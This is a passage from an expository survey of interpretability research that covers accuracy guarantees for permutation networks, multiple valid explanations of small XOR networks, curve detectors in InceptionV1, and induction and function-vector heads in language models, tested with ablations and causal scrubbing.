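The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every question. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The average guaranteed accuracy across all 100 networks was 50.4%.

In many of the failures, the network did differ from the account. In some networks, the neurons didn't share a direction, so there was no common set of heights. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average guarantee of 91.7%. Networks without a shared direction also had higher losses and larger weights, so training had probably settled on a worse solution.

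The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. It identifies which rearrangements a neuron treats alike, but not the values the neuron assigns to them, and it leaves the output weights mostly unspecified, so the program has to assume the worst case for both. The experiments included no separate program for the matrix account, but Wu and colleagues report that they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This isn't surprising for the matrix account, since it doesn't explain how the network carries out the multiplication step.

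A guarantee of 0% counts against calling the coset account complete, but it doesn't refute the account. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, turning an informal explanation into a program involves judgement, and some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. All 100 networks fitted the earlier descriptions of individual neurons, including the networks that nobody can yet explain properly. Researchers who had checked only those descriptions and run the usual ablations would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

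### Whether a network has only one explanation

The two accounts of the permutation networks could be reconciled because each was partly right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests would single out one explanation even if researchers could try every possible explanation. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it, and Méloux and colleagues applied the same idea to explanations.

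They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways, such as "*A* or *B*, but not both" and "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". The network is small enough that they could search for explanations exhaustively, or nearly so, from two directions.

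Starting from the network, the researchers found 85 circuits that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 ways of reading its neurons as logical operations that were consistent with the activations. Starting from two algorithms for computing XOR, they looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

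Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers but still left multiple explanations. The last layers of a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

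These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The network has only six hidden neurons, so many of the 85 circuits must share most of their parts, and Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different places as a conflict. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so an explanation has much less to fit than an account of a permutation network, which has to match 120 logits for each of 14,400 pairs of permutations. But it is harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms both passed a strict intervention test. A compact proof wouldn't show which explanation is correct either, because it guarantees the network's accuracy but doesn't rule out other explanations that might support an equally good proof.

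Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. The researchers doubt that someone who wants a single explanation could find it just by choosing the simplest candidate, since in their experiments simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one. They think it may help to require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including parts it would otherwise leave out.

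*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives evidence from language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. An automatic search found different circuits when the inputs varied, but these circuits were functionally interchangeable. This suggests that circuits aren't unique in larger models either. It also makes the problem look less serious, because circuits with different components needn't represent rival accounts of what the model does.

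*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines which claims about a mechanism a limited number of experiments can establish. One example is enough to show that a circuit of a given size can perform the task, but to show that no smaller circuit can, researchers have to rule out every smaller one. Showing that an explanation is the only one that fits would also take many experiments, because researchers would have to rule out every alternative.

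## Curve detectors in an image classifier

Every network described so far learned a task with an exact rule, such as adding two numbers or combining two permutations, so researchers knew what a correct solution had to do. Nobody can write down such a rule for recognising a dog in a photograph. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) as their entry in that year's ImageNet competition. It had one-twelfth as many parameters as the 2012 winner and was much more accurate.

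In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten of the classifier's neurons. All ten are in the fifth layer, mixed3b, and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves in one orientation. An arch and a bowl, for example, are the same curve in opposite orientations. The ten neurons make up roughly a thousandth of the network, which has about 10,000 neurons according to Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) in *Thread: Circuits*.

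Training rewarded the network only for naming the right category, not for detecting curves. When the Circuits articles appeared, many researchers assumed that neurons in such a network could represent recognisable things. Others suspected that networks respond mostly to texture, or to patterns no person would notice. Curves were a good test case because they lie between edges, which nearly everyone agreed networks detect, and ears or faces, which were much more controversial. A program can also draw as many curves as an experiment needs.

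Calling a neuron a curve detector implies that curves themselves activate it, rather than something that often appears alongside them. It also implies that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and that it has no unrelated function. No single experiment tests all three claims, so Cammarata and colleagues used several.

### What makes the neurons fire

Feature visualisation produces an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the activation. For the ten neurons, it always produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded the program for making the images differ from one another. If a neuron responded about equally to curves and cat faces, some of its images should have shown cat faces. The method also gives evidence that the curves themselves cause the activation, because the program adds only what increases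 it. In a photograph, the cause could instead be the wheel or clock that the curve belongs to.

However, optimised images only show how a neuron behaves when it is most strongly activated. As Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge, a neuron could behave differently at lower activations, or respond weakly to a second kind of image that the optimisation never produces. The images also look nothing like the photographs the network normally processes. Feature visualisation is therefore good evidence of what can activate a neuron, but much weaker evidence of what usually does.

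For the usual case, the researchers sorted ImageNet images by how strongly they activate neuron 379, one of the ten. Its value before ReLU averages about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. The images changed gradually with the neuron's value:

| Value before ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves close to the neuron's own orientation |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly misaligned or otherwise imperfect |
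| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

Many of the images that activate the neuron most strongly show clocks, so it could be a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues checked this by tracing which neurons in the previous layer had activated it. Each of those neurons contributes its activation times its weight. The researchers used feature visualisation to turn these contributions back into pictures, which showed the curves in the photographs.

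Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and images with no curve. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and nearly all the images that activated the neuron strongly were curves. But he had labelled many of the images that activated it less strongly "unrelated". When the researchers looked at the contribution pictures for these, they found subtle curves in many, and concluded that the neuron was a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases.

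That conclusion is less certain than the rest. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages, which made it hard to tell whether a faint curve was real. The contribution pictures can't confirm that a curve is there, because they show what the contributing neurons normally respond to. If an early curve detector fires by mistake, its contribution will still look like a curve. A second person labelling the same photographs would have been a more independent check.

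Weak activations matter because they are many orders of magnitude more common than strong ones, and most of the images that Cammarata would label as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and to how rarely clear curves occur in photographs. They argue that counting images gives too much importance to cases where the neuron barely fires, so they weight each activation by its size instead. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 images then counts as much as an activation of 10 that occurs once in 20. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output, leaving 45% that the labels don't explain.

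### Drawing and rotating curves

Photographs aren't labelled with the radius and orientation of every curve in them, so Cammarata and colleagues drew curves with known values. The best of these simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet, and had an orientation and radius similar to those in the optimised images. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Tight curves worked over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones, as one would expect, because a tight curve turns through more directions. The neurons also responded somewhat to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations.

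Because the neurons respond to curves of so many radii, Cammarata and colleagues used angles to test whether they would respond to any shape with the right orientation. The neurons responded when either side of an angle lined up with part of the curve they detect, and responded most when the whole angle looked most like that curve. The researchers then rounded off the corner in stages, and the strongest activation rose at every stage. The neurons therefore respond to curvature, though not exclusively.

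To check that the ten neurons detect the same feature at different orientations, the researchers rotated photographs that activate one of them. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose, and so on around the circle. This makes it unlikely that the neurons respond to different things in real photographs, a possibility that their similar-looking optimised images had left open.

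The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or radius sometimes moved an activation by several standard deviations. The researchers call the neurons "fragile and non-robust", and they found the same problem in edge detectors as early as the second layer. On average, a neuron does fire less and less as a curve turns away from the neuron's preferred orientation, but that description doesn't predict these jumps.

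Drawings can also mislead. In drawings, neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, appeared to detect upward-facing curves, with confusing extra responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the researchers think of it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

### Building a curve from edges

The experiments above treat the neurons as black boxes and don't require access to the weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network builds the detectors over five layers.

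1. The first two layers contain Gabor filters, neurons that respond to an edge or a few stripes at one orientation.
2. These feed rough line detectors, and by the third layer the network has cleaner lines and some small curve detectors.
3. In the fourth layer, mixed3a, lines combine into early curve detectors. These still respond weakly to a curve in the opposite orientation, which the researchers call an echo.
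4. In mixed3b, lines and early curves combine into the ten curve detectors, which have no echoes.

At each stage, a neuron for a larger shape has positive weights from neurons for smaller shapes that lie along its tangent, which is the direction of the curve at a given point.

A much simplified arch detector shows why this works. Suppose it receives input from line detectors in three places. An arch rises on the left, is flat in the centre and falls on the right, so the inputs for those lines have a weight of +1. A bowl falls on the left and rises on the right, so the inputs for those lines have a weight of −1. All other weights are zero.

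| Shape | Left | Centre | Right | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pointed roof | +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat line | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising line | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The order matches the experiments. Curves produce the strongest response, angles produce a weaker one, and straight lines produce a response only near one orientation. The opposite curve, a bowl, makes the sum negative. Without the negative weights, it would activate the detector as much as a flat line does.

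In the trained network, each early curve detector connects to each full one through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the grid contains the arc of positive weights that Olah and colleagues found, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. When they differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that fits better. The full detector therefore responds to a large curve made of smaller pieces that each bend the right way.

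These grids are a slight simplification. Between the two layers, the network reduces the activations of mixed3a to a small number of channels, applies a ReLU, and then applies the 5-by-5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together to get one grid for each pair of neurons, which ignores the ReLU in the middle. They think this is often a useful way to view the connection, but the pattern they read isn't exactly what the network computes.

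Later neurons combine the curve detectors' outputs to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces. This supports the claim that the earlier neurons detect curves, because a neuron could respond to curves by accident while the rest of the network used its output for something else.

The layout of InceptionV1 may have made the curve circuit easier to find. Parts of the network split into parallel branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. Dynamically Typed's *Distill: Branch Specialization*, a summary of work by Voss and colleagues (2021), describes how all 30 curve-related features in the layer mixed3b ended up in one of its four branches. Researchers isolating the curve circuit can therefore ignore most of that layer. Voss and colleagues suspect that a feedback loop during training caused the features to group together.

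### One weight pattern, many rotations

Nobody has to work out ten separate circuits for the ten neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, showed that much of InceptionV1 consists of rotated, resized, recoloured or mirrored copies of the same features, with weights that change to match. The mathematical term is equivariance, and the condition is

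*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is a patch of an image and *f*(*x*) is the list of ten activations. On the left, *g* rotates the patch from one detector's orientation to the next. On the right, *g* moves every activation one place along the list. Suppose an arch produces the activations 9, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4. If the family is equivariant, the rotated arch produces 4, 9, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The trained neurons satisfy this only approximately, partly because their orientations aren't evenly spaced.

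The same symmetry appears in the weights. The article shows four early curve detectors, a quarter turn apart, connected to four later ones. Each pair is connected by a grid of weights, which makes 16 grids. If the symmetry were exact, the weights would depend only on the angle between the two detectors, so four of the grids would determine the other twelve. In the grids that connect detectors of the same orientation, one arc of positive weights appears four times, turned by 90 degrees each time. The grids for opposite orientations contain the matching arc of negative weights. Olah and colleagues chose these detectors because their weights are unusually clean, so most of the circuit probably looks messier.

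Convolution saves work in a similar way, because researchers have to study only one copy of each neuron instead of tens of thousands. Designers build that repetition into convolutional networks, whereas the rotated copies emerged during training.

Olah and colleagues tested the idea by training a new network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond the same way at every rotation. The design guaranteed rotated copies but did not determine which features they would detect. The researchers predicted that the sets would include the families they had already found in InceptionV1. The sets did include curve detectors, along with detectors for object boundaries, sharp bulges and the direction of fur. The network classified images very badly, which the researchers attributed to not trying to tune it.

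Researchers have to check equivariance in each case, because one neuron in a family may have slightly different connections from the others or respond to one extra kind of image. Finding the families also took Olah and colleagues a lot of work.

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, image classifiers with quite different designs, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. This supports the universality hypothesis for curve detectors, but the researchers call their evidence anecdotal. They hadn't compared the weights systematically, so the other networks might build their curve detectors differently. Such differences occur among the modular addition networks, which share circular representations but combine them in different ways.

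### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

If researchers understand how a circuit works, they should be able to write a new one. Cammarata and colleagues did this for curves. One researcher set all the weights of an artificial circuit without looking at the trained ones, using only the layer-by-layer procedure of detecting edges, then lines, then early curves, then curves. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, more than 100 times as many as ARC's 432-parameter network. They could be set by hand because most are rotated or shifted copies of a few patterns.

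*Curve Circuits* compares the artificial detectors with the trained ones on drawn curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons, which have only the tidy pattern found in the large weights, responded approximately as the trained ones do. This shows, as the other evidence does not, that the pattern is enough to detect curves without the many small weights that nobody understands.

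The hand-built circuit doesn't fully replace the trained one, because it doesn't handle different colours and textures as well. Drawn curves on plain backgrounds are the easiest case. Detecting curves reliably in natural photographs is a hard problem that conventional image-processing methods arguably haven't solved, and some of the weights that the hand-built version leaves out presumably help with it. The comparison also can't show that the trained network follows the same procedure in every detail, for the same reason that ARC's hand-built networks couldn't. The evidence is stronger here than in ARC's case, though, because researchers had already found the pattern in the trained weights.

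The result is an account of a circuit rather than a whole network, and it was tested by reconstruction. It does not include a calculation of how often the ten neurons respond to something other than a curve, which ARC's standard would require.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family, but the work took months. They say that they understood the basics at first glance and that this is usually possible for other families, so the months went into details and rigour. Even so, a similar effort for every family among 10,000 neurons would be enormous, and a first glance would not have revealed the fragile responses or the 45% of neuron 379's output that the labels don't explain.

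### Curve detectors spread across several neurons

The trained curve detectors respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. There is no accepted explanation for this. It may be because wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, or because the effect helps the network detect fur. Cammarata and colleagues also suggest that it could be a side effect of a convenient way to build the detectors. Edge detectors in the second layer receive negative weights from perpendicular lines in the first, so a perpendicular line might switch off something that would otherwise suppress the curve detector. The effect also occurs in line detectors and in other networks.

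A more important problem is that although the ten neurons together respond to curves all the way round, their response is weak in two large ranges of orientations and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues pointed out that "double curve" detectors, neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill these gaps. But the response of one such neuron doesn't show which of its two orientations is present. Anyone who studied only neurons with a single clear meaning would conclude that the network detects some orientations poorly.

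Gorton (2024) returned to the early layers of InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, a tool that researchers had mostly used on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It first converts the activations into feature values, then adds up one direction per active feature to reconstruct the original activations. Training reduces

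reconstruction error + λ × total size of the feature values

where λ sets how heavily the second term counts. The first term keeps the features faithful to the layer, and the second discourages the use of many features at once. For mixed3b, Gorton's standard setting allowed eight times as many features as there are neurons, so the autoencoder had plenty of room to separate meanings that share a neuron.

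Some of the resulting features matched the known curve detectors. Others detected curves at orientations in the gaps, which no single neuron represents cleanly. Gorton also found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. These results fit the superposition explanation, in which a network spreads a feature over several neurons.

The agreement on the known detectors is reassuring because the method had no information about which neurons Cammarata and colleagues had selected. The new detectors mean that the original family of curve detectors was incomplete, even within one layer. They don't undermine the account of how the ten neurons work, but they make it harder to say where the curve circuit ends, since some of its detectors share neurons with other features.

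## Induction heads in language models

An induction head follows a simple rule: after A B … A, it predicts B. For example, if a story has mentioned the Dursleys and the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head raises the logit for "ley" the next time "urs" appears. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Elhage and colleagues discovered these attention heads in a two-layer transformer with no MLP layers, and worked out from its weights how they operate. A few months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, even in very large models. In-context learning is the ability of language models to predict later text better than earlier text because they have more context to draw on.

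### What a head attends to and what it moves

Two matrices describe an attention head. If *x*ᵢ is the residual stream at position *i*, then

score of position *j* as seen from position *i* = *x*ᵢᵀ *W*_QK *x*ⱼ

output at position *i* = sum over *j* of (attention from *i* to *j*) × *W*_OV *x*ⱼ

The query-key matrix *W*_QK determines where the head attends by comparing the query from the current position with the key from each earlier position. The output-value matrix *W*_OV determines what the head adds to the residual stream from the positions it attends to.

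In a one-layer model without MLP layers, each vector that a head reads contains only one token's embedding, apart from information about position. Elhage and colleagues could therefore multiply the embedding and unembedding into the two matrices to get two tables, each with a row and a column for every token. One table shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. The other shows how much each attended token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say that such a model no longer holds any algorithmic mystery, but they compare understanding it to understanding a large database, which contains too much for anyone to keep in mind.

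The tables explain some strange mistakes. A head that attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" can help complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But its output depends only on the attended token, "keep", so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely after either word, including in the mistaken phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Most heads in the one-layer model (10 of 12, by one measure) copy tokens. They attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raise the logits of those tokens. This is a crude kind of in-context learning that relies on statistics from training about which tokens tend to follow which.

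### How two heads continue a pattern

In the sequence A B C A, the head at the last A should attend to B because B came right after the first A. One layer of ordinary attention can't do this, because the score compares the last A with the token B, and the vector for B contains no information about which token preceded it.

A second layer solves the problem:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token it finds there. The residual stream at B now also contains the information that the previous token was A.
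2. In the second layer, the induction head at the last A compares the current token with this added information at every position. B gets the highest score.
3. The induction head attends to B and copies B's own identity to the last position, which raises the logit for B.

| Position | Token | Previous token, as written by the first head | Match with the current token, A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
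| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

If the current token hasn't appeared before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

Two heads compose when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, according to whether the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries, keys or values. Composition through queries or keys changes where the later head attends, and composition through values changes what information it moves. Induction uses key composition. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, they found only key composition to be significant, and it linked one first-layer head to some of the second-layer heads. They later corrected their diagram of these measurements because of a software bug. Ablating all the paths that run through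 the values of two heads in turn also had little effect on the loss.

One further test of the explanation used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about ordinary text are useless. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier copy.

The second test examined the weights. The explanation requires the output-value matrix to make each token raise its own logit, and the query-key matrix, read through the previous-token head, to match each token with itself. Both matrices should therefore have positive eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that the matrix maps some combination of tokens to a positive multiple of itself. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in all the induction heads the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive. The researchers had first noticed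 these heads because of their strong composition, but that didn't guarantee this result, since strong composition could just as well have been negative. The test doesn't prove the explanation, because some matrices with only positive eigenvalues still lower the logits of particular tokens that they are supposed to copy.

As with modular addition, different models can produce the same behaviour with different circuits. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a mechanism that uses positions. On A B C A, an earlier head at the last A attends to the first A and copies its position, 1. The induction head's query then shifts this by one, so the head attends to position 2, where B is. The two heads therefore compose through queries instead of keys.

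### A sudden change early in training

Reading the weights becomes much harder once a model has MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues redefined induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. Researchers can use this definition to find induction heads in a model of any size, but it no longer specifies how the heads work.

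They studied 34 transformers, saving copies during training. The small ones had one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without. Olsson and colleagues also used six "full-scale" models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated an in-context learning score:

score = average loss on the 50th token − average loss on the 500th token

The paper's formal definition of the score has the opposite sign. A score of 0.4 means that, on geometric average, the model assigns the 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the 50th.

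In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then hardly changed. Induction heads formed in the same period. The training loss also fell faster for a while, which left a visible bump in its curve. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

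The jump resembles the sudden rise in test accuracy in the modular addition networks, but these models were never trained on the same data twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain it. The predictions changed as induction would change them. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, a model got much better at completing later mentions of "The Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

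The timing is only a correlation. Olsson and colleagues point out that the model may learn at this moment to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They also had only about 15 saved copies of each full-scale model, so events that happened at different times could look simultaneous. Even if the score stays constant after the jump, different heads may become responsible for it later.

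### Changing the architecture and removing heads

To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues altered the attention heads so that a single layer could do induction. They mixed each position's key with the key before it:

new *k*ⱼ = *s* × *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) × *k*ⱼ₋₁

Training sets a separate value of *s*, between 0 and 1, for each head. When *s* is low, the key at B mostly describes the A before it, so the model no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump in small models, but it leaves open whether large models can also produce it another way.

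The strongest evidence comes from ablations, in which the researchers removed attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in total across the small models and their saved copies. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the jump to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

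These ablations removed a head's output but left the attention patterns of later heads unchanged. A previous-token head mainly works by changing where later heads attend, so this test would miss most of its importance. The ablations test which heads deliver the useful information, but they don't test the whole two-head circuit.

The full-scale models were too expensive to test in this way. Olsson and colleagues summarised the strength of their evidence themselves:

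| Claim about in-context learning | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the researchers relied partly on examples of heads that do more than literal copying. In the 40-layer model, one head helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Another handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads also met the definition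 based on random tokens. But the translation head's copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. The researchers guess that later layers have to process the translation head's output further.

They also argued that because small and large models go through the same jump, with similar scores before and after, the simplest assumption is that the same mechanism causes it in both. Later evidence is consistent with the timing. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that several other types of attention head also appear after similar amounts of training in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But if many kinds of head appear on a regular schedule, it is harder to attribute a change that happens at the same time to any one of them.

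The score is about 0.4 for both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters, which weakens the argument from continuity. The large model predicts much better at every position, but most of its advantage appears within the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't cover. The score may therefore not capture what people usually mean when they say that large models learn from context.

### Testing the simple story with causal scrubbing

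Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter way to test an explanation of a circuit. Such an explanation implies that some activations don't matter for a given prediction. The researchers replace those activations with ones from an unrelated text, and if the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. Unlike an ordinary ablation, causal scrubbing also tests which information a component uses.

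Redwood applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer model without MLP layers in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022). When Redwood replaced the whole output of the model's two induction heads with their output on another text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. A complete explanation should recover all of this 0.053 increase.

The simple story makes three claims about the inputs of an induction head. Tested one at a time, they recovered the following shares of the difference:

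- The values depend only on the embedding of the attended token: 90%.
- The keys depend only on what the previous-token head copies from the preceding token: 79%.
- The queries depend only on the embedding of the current token: 51%.

All three together recovered only 35%. The researchers then refined the explanation step by step.

| Explanation | Difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple story | 35% |
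| Include the average effect of all first-layer heads | 62% |
| Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| For queries, treat three first-layer heads as if they always attended to the current token | 86% |
| Allow for some exceptions in the previous-token head | 89% |

The second refinement makes sense because a match on two tokens is better evidence of a repeated phrase than a match on one. The third concerns heads that attend to every copy of the current token. If "Democratic" appears four times, such a head may spread its attention over all four. But in the first layer each copy has the same embedding, so the result is nearly the same as attending to the latest one. In one exception, the vocabulary splits the apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, and the previous-token head skips over them to attend to "I".

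Another version recovered 91% by leaving the previous-token head and the three self-attending heads intact. The researchers preferred the more specific versions, since making an explanation less specific can always increase the amount it recovers. They also chose tokens after which induction is especially helpful, and the explanations recover less when all tokens are included.

Earlier tests by the same organisation seem more favourable. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Redwood's Adam Scherlis reported replacing attention patterns with idealised ones. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing that head. For the induction head, a pattern that attended to exact A B … A matches, or to the first token when there was no match, recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches on two tokens added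 10 percentage points. These results don't conflict with the causal scrubbing results, because Scherlis's tests idealise one attention pattern and leave the rest of the model alone, while causal scrubbing restricts all the inputs of the induction heads at once.

Barez and colleagues describe the previous-token head and the induction head as sufficient for the behaviour in a small two-layer model. Their account correctly explains how induction is possible, but it leaves out most of the effect of the trained heads in Redwood's model, even though that model is about as simple as a model with induction heads can be.

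### Several heads and their shared parts

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why a model develops more than one induction head and why they appear so suddenly. They trained two-layer transformers without MLP layers on a small artificial task. The model sees two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and must give its label. The labels are reassigned at random for every sequence, so memorising the pairings doesn't help.

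With five labels, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model first reached about 50% by choosing between the two labels it had just seen, and stayed there for a while. Then induction heads formed and accuracy climbed to 99.99%.

All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest one reduced accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other made almost no difference. When Singh and colleagues switched off every second-layer head except the strongest, the network still reached about 98% accuracy. The other seven together did equally well without it. The heads' contributions add up, and each can compensate for the loss of another, so removing one at a time can make them all seem unimportant.

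The previous-token heads in the layer below were also redundant. The model had three, and each was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. Describing the circuit as one previous-token head paired with one induction head is therefore a simplification here too. Models trained with a single second-layer head also learned the task, though later.

To find out what has to develop before the jump, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which holds chosen activations at fixed values throughout training. If a model learns sooner, or without a plateau, when one part is already in place, the development of that part was probably delaying learning. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the matching step, in which the head finds the right token to attend to, and had assumed that copying was easy. Singh and colleagues identified three subcircuits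 that develop smoothly, one of which does the copying. They think the interaction between the three may produce the sudden drop in loss. The properties of the training data also affect how quickly each subcircuit forms, which helps explain why the jump comes earlier on some datasets than on others.

This is causal evidence about training, which Olsson and colleagues mostly lacked. But the task is much narrower than ordinary text, and a model can succeed at it only by using the context.

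### Function-vector heads

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is more specific than a falling loss. A few-shot prompt contains worked examples of a task followed by an item for the model to complete, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". An induction head can't produce "small" by literal copying if the word hasn't appeared in the prompt.

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found another mechanism that can produce in-context learning. Certain attention heads produce a function vector, a compact representation of the task. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task even when the prompt has no examples.

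Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured how much a head contributes to a function vector in three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts with correct examples of a task.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" might be paired with "short".
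3. Run the model on the corrupted prompts with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

To test for induction, researchers repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would copy. The definition by Olsson and colleagues also requires the head to copy that token, which this score doesn't measure.

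The function-vector heads and induction heads were mostly different. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors.

That correlation matters for ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as earlier researchers had found. They then repeated the test but spared any head in the top 2% by function-vector score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The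 two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, but function-vector heads mattered increasingly more than induction heads as model size grew.

They also measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier paper therefore comes from the two papers using "in-context learning" to mean different things.

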